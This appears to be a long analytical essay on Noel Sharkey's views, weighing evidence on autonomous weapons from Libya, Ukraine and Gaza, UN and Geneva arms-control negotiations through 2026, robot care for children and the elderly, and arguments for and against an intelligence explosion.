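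The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had used its autonomous mode in any particular attack, or that one had killed anybody, though many newspapers took the case as the first time a robot had hunted people down by itself. The head of the manufacturer, STM, later insisted that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button, although the company had advertised its autonomous functions. The case shows that a weapon on a battlefield could probably attack autonomously, but not how well it told fighters from civilians.

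The evidence from Ukraine is stronger. Jamming often cuts the radio link to a small attack drone during its final approach, so both sides have added terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks onto it, and software then steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

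A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. Bondar's figures also measure how often drones reach their targets, not whether those targets were the right ones. They do explain why armies want the technology. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, treats drones in general as autonomous weapons, which makes the change look more complete than it is.

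In October 2023 a Ukrainian company told *New Scientist* that its Saker Scout drone had found and attacked targets without human help, on a small scale. The drone's software could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, such as tanks. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets with an onboard computer. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side of the war, the first from the drone's manufacturer. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can attack without human intervention, though a person may still have piloted them in a given attack.

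None of these accounts includes an error rate for civilians. The front line is also an easy test, because most civilians have fled and a tank is easier to identify than an insurgent. The record so far supports Schmitt's claim that such weapons could be lawful in some places, but it gives little support to Arkin's larger hope that they could work among civilians.

Surrender is difficult even at the front. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The pilots understood him, dropped a note with instructions and led him to their lines, but a drone in the last seconds of automatic guidance would have hit him.

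### Real soldiers and real supervision

Arkin's supporters compare machines with how soldiers actually behave, and often accuse their critics of comparing them with ideal soldiers. They can point to a terrible example from the war in Ukraine. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians, killing almost 150. The operators had live video and time to look, and a person chose each target, but none of this protected civilians from operators who wanted to kill them.

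A governor would probably not have protected them either, because commanders who order or tolerate such attacks would not install one, or would remove it. Arkin designed it for an army that wants to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes break it.

The evidence from Gaza is more favourable to Sharkey. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a program that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a check of a sample had found errors in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 wrong names if the rate held for the whole list. Even so, one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that the program identified terrorists and described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

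Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets and carried out the attacks. If the officers' account is right, approval became a formality, as Sharkey predicted for level 3 of his scale. A treaty limited to weapons that operate without human approval would then not cover one of the most worrying military uses of AI.

The comparison with human soldiers also has to include the number of attacks. Suppose a machine wrongly kills civilians in 2% of its attacks, and soldiers do so in 4% of theirs. If the machine is so cheap and safe to use that the army makes three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half, assuming each wrongful attack kills the same number. Arkin's argument is about the rate of wrongful attacks and Sharkey's warning about easier wars is about the number of attacks, but nobody has good data on either.

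### Whether a ban could be enforced

The war in Ukraine supports Anderson and Waxman's point about small steps. The same drone, camera and processor can be used for terminal guidance or for a free search, and switching between them may take a software update. An inspector who examined the drone in a warehouse could not tell how its owner would use it.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both members of ICRAC, proposed a way around this in 2013. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the video and the operator's command, and compute a short digital code from it at the time. Any later change to the record would change the code. Inspectors could then request the record of a suspicious attack and check that nobody had altered it. This might work between states that want to prove their compliance, but a state could still fail to report an attack or stage the human command.

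A treaty can also work by making a weapon disreputable. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) mentions a hopeful precedent, the 1995 agreement restricting blinding laser weapons. Armies had little use for those lasers, but they already value autonomous guidance. The ban on anti-personnel mines, one of Sharkey's models, has weakened under similar pressure. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

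Arkin is less opposed to restrictions than his role in the debate suggests. He has supported a moratorium until the technology is proven. In 2019 he joined Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns for a ban, and several others in proposing a five-year moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would permanently ban both those weapons and unpredictable ones, and restrict the rest. Such a treaty could still allow autonomous weapons to attack warships and tanks, as in Schmitt's examples.

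### The UN votes and American policy

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) gives the votes in favour for the first two years. The other figures for those years come from two 2024 Human Rights Watch publications, *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* and *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*. The 2025 result comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

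| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for the next resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The totals have hardly changed since 2024, but the United States has gone from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. China abstained on all three resolutions in the table. Ukraine, which had more reason than most states to want the weapons, abstained in 2024.

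These votes are not binding, and a state can vote in favour without supporting a ban. The 2025 resolution asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to work towards finishing a set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

American policy at home also permits autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some supervised missile defences, among others, are exempt. In principle, a weapon at Sharkey's level 5 could be approved. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 suggests that the Pentagon does not want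 a supplier to impose a stricter rule.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

The parties to the convention made some progress in September 2026, when 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At their review conference in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty. EconoTimes reported that the United States supported further work towards a non-binding instrument and that Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions premature.

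About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia's objections over procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

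They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the omission of "negotiate" was deliberate and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument may or may not be legally binding. The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement, while Deen's headline calls it a dead end. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* was probably more accurate in saying that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

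If the next two years produce no agreement, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with cluster munitions. They would no longer need Russian or American consent and could write much stricter rules. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, at least at first.

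## Sharkey on machine intelligence, robot carers and the singularity

Sharkey's distrust of autonomous weapons is part of a wider scepticism about artificial intelligence. He explained it to the journalist Nic Fleming in an interview that *New Scientist* published at the end of August 2009 under the online title "Why AI is a dangerous dream". The magazine's introduction, which CR4's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009) reproduces, describes him as a former believer in AI who had come to see it as a dangerous myth.

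### Machines that seem to think

World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009) quotes Sharkey praising AI's "outstanding engineering achievements", which help scientists to model living systems. He complained, though, that people gave machines credit for their programmers' intelligence.

His example was chess, which people need intelligence to play well, but which computers won by calculating enormous numbers of moves. *Robots will not take over the world* (Wieland, 2015), an article for a creationist magazine, quotes Sharkey's description of such feats as smart things that machines do in dumb ways. The example became dated in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Sharkey could still deny that AlphaZero understands chess,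 but he could no longer attribute its success to brute force.

Sharkey also said there was no evidence that human intelligence works like a computer program. Some people took this to mean he believed in a supernatural mind. He replied that the brain is a physical system, but possibly one that a computer can't recreate.

Bishop, a fellow member of ICRAC, supports that possibility with an argument from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes to the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand either.

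A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Other critics think the symbols must be connected to the world. Tony Prescott, a roboticist at Sharkey's university, holds a related view, according to the University of Sheffield's *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*. He thinks language models don't understand meaning, but that several AI systems linked in a brain-like design, inside a robot's body, could be as intelligent as people.

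Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't show any limit on what a machine can do, because Searle assumes that the man's answers are perfect. The argument therefore supports Sharkey's doubts about machines' understanding but not his doubts about their ability.

Sharkey attributes the belief in thinking machines to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human thought or feeling in a machine. Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* (2009) quotes him comparing modern roboticists with Hero of Alexandria, who built automata in the first century and used tricks to make them seem alive. A silicone face that imitates sympathy is a newer trick. Sharkey thought AI would progress faster if researchers admitted that these are tricks. He feared that otherwise people would entrust war, policing and the care of the vulnerable to machines that cannot feel compassion.

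### Robot nannies

In 2010, Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, also of the University of Sheffield, examined one such use in *The crying shame of robot nannies*. The paper starts with a Hello Kitty robot that could recognise faces and call children by name. Its marketing recommended it to parents without much time for their child. In an online review that the Sharkeys could not authenticate, a parent reported that a little boy called the robot "Kitty Mommy".

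They have better evidence that children treat robots as companions. In one experiment, preschool children played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. The children gave similar answers about the two toys, and about two-thirds attributed mental states to AIBO. But they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times, so their answers did not reliably predict how they treated the toys.

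In another study, 60 children aged five to thirteen met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one robot, Kismet, failed to speak, children said it was deaf, shy or asleep. The researchers then showed the children how the robots worked, but this didn't seem to change their view. A warning that a robot is only a machine may therefore do little good.

The Sharkeys do not object to harmless illusions, such as a puppet show that makes lifeless things seem alive. They think the illusion becomes a harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship with a robot or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

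Their main worry is attachment, a small child's emotional bond with its main carer. A secure bond depends on a carer who notices the child's signals and works out what they mean. A robot could respond to crying at once without knowing whether the child has lost a toy or suffered abuse. Mothers who often misread their babies, for example by playing with a baby who is tired, tend to have insecurely attached children. The Sharkeys infer that a child left mainly with a robot would form an insecure attachment at best.

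They also discuss Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, in which baby monkeys grew up with a cloth-covered dummy instead of a mother. The monkeys clung to the dummy and were braver when it was there, but they developed abnormally. The Sharkeys similarly accept a robot as a last resort in a terrible orphanage, where it might be better than nothing.

The Sharkeys acknowledge that all of this is reasoning by analogy, because nobody has raised a child with a robot and it would be unethical to try. They have no objection to robots as toys or in therapy, and they think a couple of hours a day with one is probably no worse than television. Bryson argues in *why robot nannies probably wont do much psychological damage* that the Sharkeys overstate the danger. She points out that an AI is more reliable and predictable than most carers, but adds that this might make some children less attached to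 their parents. The Sharkeys place themselves in the middle ground in their response, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010).

Better robots could make the problem worse. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, published in *Science* in 2008, Sharkey warned that parents might leave children without human contact for many hours, or even days, because the robot kept them physically safe. Neglect would also be harder to prove. A British court sentenced two parents to two years in prison for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions. If a robot had been watching the child and the parents could have returned within minutes, the prosecution would have had a much weaker case.

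### Robots in elder care

The Sharkeys are more hopeful about robot care for old people. *Granny and the robots*, their 2012 paper, raises six concerns: less human contact, a feeling of being handled like an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception that treats adults as children, and uncertainty over how much control a confused person should have over a robot. But human care can also be degrading. The paper quotes a woman who found her husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A robotic wheelchair that came when he called could have spared him that. Much depends on whether the patient controls the machine or the staff use it to move him about.

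Evidence that robots relieve loneliness is mixed. In one trial, care home residents who spent time with either AIBO or a living dog became less lonely. The control group had neither. The Sharkeys object that almost any attention might have helped, and that a person who came to chat would have been a fairer comparison. The novelty can also wear off. Residents of a Japanese home liked a talking robot called ifbot for about a month, and the home's director said stuffed animals were more popular.

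A robotic seal called Paro did better. Residents of another home talked to one another more when it was there and showed fewer signs of stress. This benefit doesn't require anyone to believe the seal is alive.

Robert Sparrow takes a stricter view, calling it unethical to try to replace genuine social interaction with robots (*In The Hands Of Machines*, 2006). The Sharkeys reply that the charge of deception is too simple, since an old person may knowingly pretend that a robot is a pet. They reject a blanket ban and propose guidelines, such as a limit on how long a person may be alone with a robot. It is reasonable for Sharkey to support regulating care robots but banning autonomous weapons, because a home can take away a robot that makes a resident lonelier, but nobody can undo a mistaken attack.

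His worry about anthropomorphism has become more relevant since then. The nanny paper predicted superficially convincing conversation within five to ten years, which was only slightly too early. Such conversation doesn't require a robot body. The Strategist's *Can artificial intelligence really think* (2025) reports that people use language models as coaches and therapists, and that many are convinced the models are almost sentient.

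### The case for a singularity

The best argument for a singularity doesn't require machines to be sentient. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could start the cycle of self-improvement that most definitions of the singularity include. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

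Whether it would really be explosive depends on two numbers. Suppose that each generation of AI does research *r* times as fast as the last, but that each new improvement requires *h* times as much research. If the first generation takes *T* years to produce its successor, the next takes *T*(*h*/*r*) years, and so on. When *h* is smaller than *r*, the total time is

*T* + *T*(*h*/*r*) + *T*(*h*/*r*)² + … = *T* ÷ (1 − *h*/*r*).

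If *T* is two years, *r* is 2 and *h* is 1, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before then, but it could still go very far. If *h* is also 2, every generation takes two years and there is no explosion. If *h* is larger than *r*, progress slows down.

Ray Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) begins with the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much computing after twenty years and a million times as much after forty. Kurzweil traced this trend back through transistors, valves and electromechanical relays, so he didn't expect it to end with the silicon chip. He estimated how much computing a brain does, assumed that brain research would help supply the software, and predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

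Sharkey called such predictions fairy tales. He rejects the premise that intelligence is computation, and if that premise is false, more computing need not produce more intelligence. Bishop adds an image from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus of a monkey that gets nearer to the moon by climbing a tree but will never reach it that way. Other roboticists have been equally impatient, and Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly.

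Kurzweil's argument is vulnerable here, because faster hardware is useless without the right program. Good's argument is less vulnerable, because it needs machines that can do AI research, and they could do that without thinking as people do or understanding anything in Searle's sense. A better objection to Good is that research gets harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Good's defenders can answer that a human researcher takes decades to train, while a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can handle.

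Sharkey also asked why machines would "want" to take over when they have no will or desire. This is a good objection to films about resentful robots, but a capable program with a badly chosen goal could cause great harm without wanting anything. A chess program has no desires either, and it still captures its opponent's queen if that helps it win.

Sharkey has stayed sceptical. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement, quoted in UKTN's *AI extinction warning* (2023), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sharkey replied in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed most of the risks on people who believed the hype, and wanted regulation of the inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing,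 courts and job interviews. Biased software is a good reason for regulation now, but it isn't evidence that more capable software will be safe. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, argued in the same collection of reactions that nobody knows a compelling reason why a computer could not do whatever a brain can, so it is prudent to treat the threat as real. He and Sharkey disagree largely about which side bears the burden of proof.

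### The evidence of late 2026

Sharkey made that statement more than three years ago, and AI has since done things that are hard to describe as tricks. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July another model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it, so Sharkey's explanation of computer chess doesn't fit this result.

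These results challenge Bishop's claim that computers lack mathematical insight. He relied on an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, which starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose claimed that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their insight cannot be computation. Critics reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the system is consistent, which they may not. The new proofs show that a computer can do creative mathematics, but they do not settle that dispute.

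There is also evidence for the first step of Good's argument. In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that AI research at Anthropic had become faster. If help from AI explains the change, *r* has begun to rise. An explosion would also require *h* to stay smaller than *r*, and nobody has shown that it will.

Models do worse on less tidy work. The research group Epoch AI reported in the same month that models still fell short of the standard it sets for its own staff.

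Sharkey was therefore wrong to expect so little of machines, though they do not yet match people at everything. This evidence does not show whether they understand anything. A believer in Searle's argument can accept every proof and still deny that the computer knew what a distance was. Mistakes do not prove a lack of understanding either, since people who understand their work also make them. Whether machines understand remains a philosophical question, but the dispute over a singularity is about what they can do, and the evidence on that now counts against Sharkey.

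### Better machines and the case for a ban

More capable AI most weakens Sharkey's claim that weapons can't tell civilians from combatants. But AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about this than it seems, because mathematicians can check a proof and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Nobody can look up whether a man with a rifle is a goatherd before the weapon fires.

The enemy will also try to deceive the weapon. Bishop cites an experiment in which researchers altered an image too slightly for people to notice, yet a neural network misclassified it. The same alteration also caused a network trained on different images to misclassify it. If an army's drones all ran similar software, they might all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary more.

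Better software could predict the harm from an attack more accurately, but it would not create agreement on how much harm is excessive. It also would not make it appropriate to blame a machine, because the machine would probably need to understand what it had done, rather than just be more skilled, before blame made sense.

Automation bias could get worse. An operator who has seen a program get 999 targets right has little reason to study the next one carefully. If the program also explains its choice in fluent, confident language, the operator may credit it with judgement it doesn't have, as children did with Kismet.

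Sharkey's warnings about easier wars and unpredictable escalation would hold even if the machines were intelligent. Faster AI research would make escalation even harder to predict, because armies would have less time to test each version before the next one arrived.

In a BBC article quoted by Afflictor's *In The Long Run, There Is A Lot To Worry About*, Sharkey calls death at the hands of a machine "the ultimate human indignity". Accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because a machine can identify a soldier perfectly without understanding what it means to kill him. Only a machine that understood this would weaken the objection, and no proof or benchmark has shown that such a machine exists.
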